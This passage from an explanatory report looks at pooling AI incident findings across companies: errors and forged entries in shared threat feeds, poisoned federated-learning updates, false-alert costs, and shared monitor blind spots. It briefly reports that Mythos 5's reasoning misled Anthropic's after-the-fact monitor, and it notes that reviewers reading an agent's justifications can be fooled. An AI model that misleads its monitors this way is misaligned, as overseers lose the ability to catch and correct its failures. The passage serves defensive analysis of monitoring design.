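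Anthropic has since started setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. In the model of pooled sightings, this would raise r, the share of noticed failures that a company reports, but not n, the share of failures that it notices. A low n was the main problem with incidents that went unseen for months.

### False reports and extra alerts

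Shared findings contain mistakes. Li and colleagues found addresses belonging to GitHub and Dropbox in feeds of malicious addresses, and a company that automatically blocked every listed address would have cut its own staff off from those services. In 13 of the 47 address feeds, more than 1% of the new entries were addresses that no traffic could have reached at the time, although some feeds may include these deliberately. Jin and colleagues found incorrect information in 19% of the entries that describe attackers.

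Someone can also plant a false report. A fraudster might report the paper supplier's genuine new account as stolen, so that other companies block payments to it or go back to the old one. Sharif's draft lists forged events, groups of fake agents that vouch for each other, and genuine events copied from one system into another. It requires recipients to check signatures, reject duplicates, and reject events with timestamps more than five minutes off unless those events follow a special procedure for late entries. A signature shows who sent a report, but a genuine member can still sign a false one.

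A group can wait for a second company to confirm each report. In the worked case, that would double the average wait for a usable warning from about six years to twelve. Confirmation also tends to filter out new findings. This happened to the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group of over 4,000 members that published a list of dangerous web domains. It added a member's submission only if VirusTotal supported it. According to *Helping hands*, a 2022 study of the group, this kept false alarms low but excluded many of the members' own finds. As a result, the list mostly repeated what the security industry already had.

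The group's list added more new information on its own subject, COVID-19. Bouwman and Le Pochat report in *Helping hands* that 58.4% of all the domains on the list were already in existing systems when the group added them, compared with only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. A group of companies that run invoice agents might likewise add more new findings than a general exchange for every kind of AI incident.

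In federated learning, a false contribution is a bad model update. If nine operators send 0.5 for a parameter and a tenth sends −9.5, the equally weighted average becomes −0.5, so one participant has made a warning sign lower the anomaly score instead of raising it. The server can use the median instead, which stays at 0.5. But this would also discard an honest operator's value that differs because only that operator has seen a new kind of failure.

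Even accurate findings create work. If a shared rule flags 0.01% of harmless runs, an operator with a million runs a day gets 100 more false alerts daily, which cost about $730,000 a year at $20 each. If a missed incident costs $50,000, the rule has to catch 15 incidents a year to pay for itself. An accounts office with 3,000 runs a year would see one false alert from the same rule about every three years, so it can adopt many more rules than a large operator.

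Some sources contain warnings whether or not an attack follows. The US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of software flaws, had entries for 11 of the 54 attacks that Emeksiz and colleagues studied and for 11 of their 12 control cases, which were serious flaws or warnings with no reported attack. The database is useful for deciding what to repair, but an analyst who treated every entry as a sign of an attack would waste a lot of time.

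Buyers of threat intelligence seem to care more about false alarms than about missed attacks. Of the 14 security professionals whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed, one said that a paid source "actually even has a negative value for us", because its alarms were mostly false and took time to check. The interviewees rarely worried about missed attacks, which are much harder to notice than false alarms.

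### Shared blind spots

If many operators adopt the same detector, they share its weaknesses. Suppose five companies each meet a new kind of misconduct once. If each uses a different detector with an 80% chance of recognising it, and the detectors' errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If they all switch to one joint detector that recognises 90% of new kinds of misconduct, each company misses half as many kinds as before, but the chance that all five miss a given kind rises to 10%.

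Companies that use the same monitor can all miss the same failure. This undermines the pooling of sightings, because a group can warn its members only about failures that somebody notices. The risk is realistic, since Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor. If five companies had used that monitor, similar reasoning by their agents could have misled it at all five.

Using different models can limit such failures. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that an attack on one family of models may not work on another, so a group of agents from several families is harder to take over. Model reviewers from several families are probably harder to fool for the same reason, but two reviewers from different developers can still share a weakness if both read the agent's justifications for its actions.

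Companies keep a wider variety of checks when they share incident reports instead of finished detectors, because each company writes its own check. Small companies may have nobody who can write one, but they could use the joint detector and add one simple rule of their own, such as the accounts office's comparison of every account number with the supplier file. That comparison works no matter how persuasive the agent's reasoning is.
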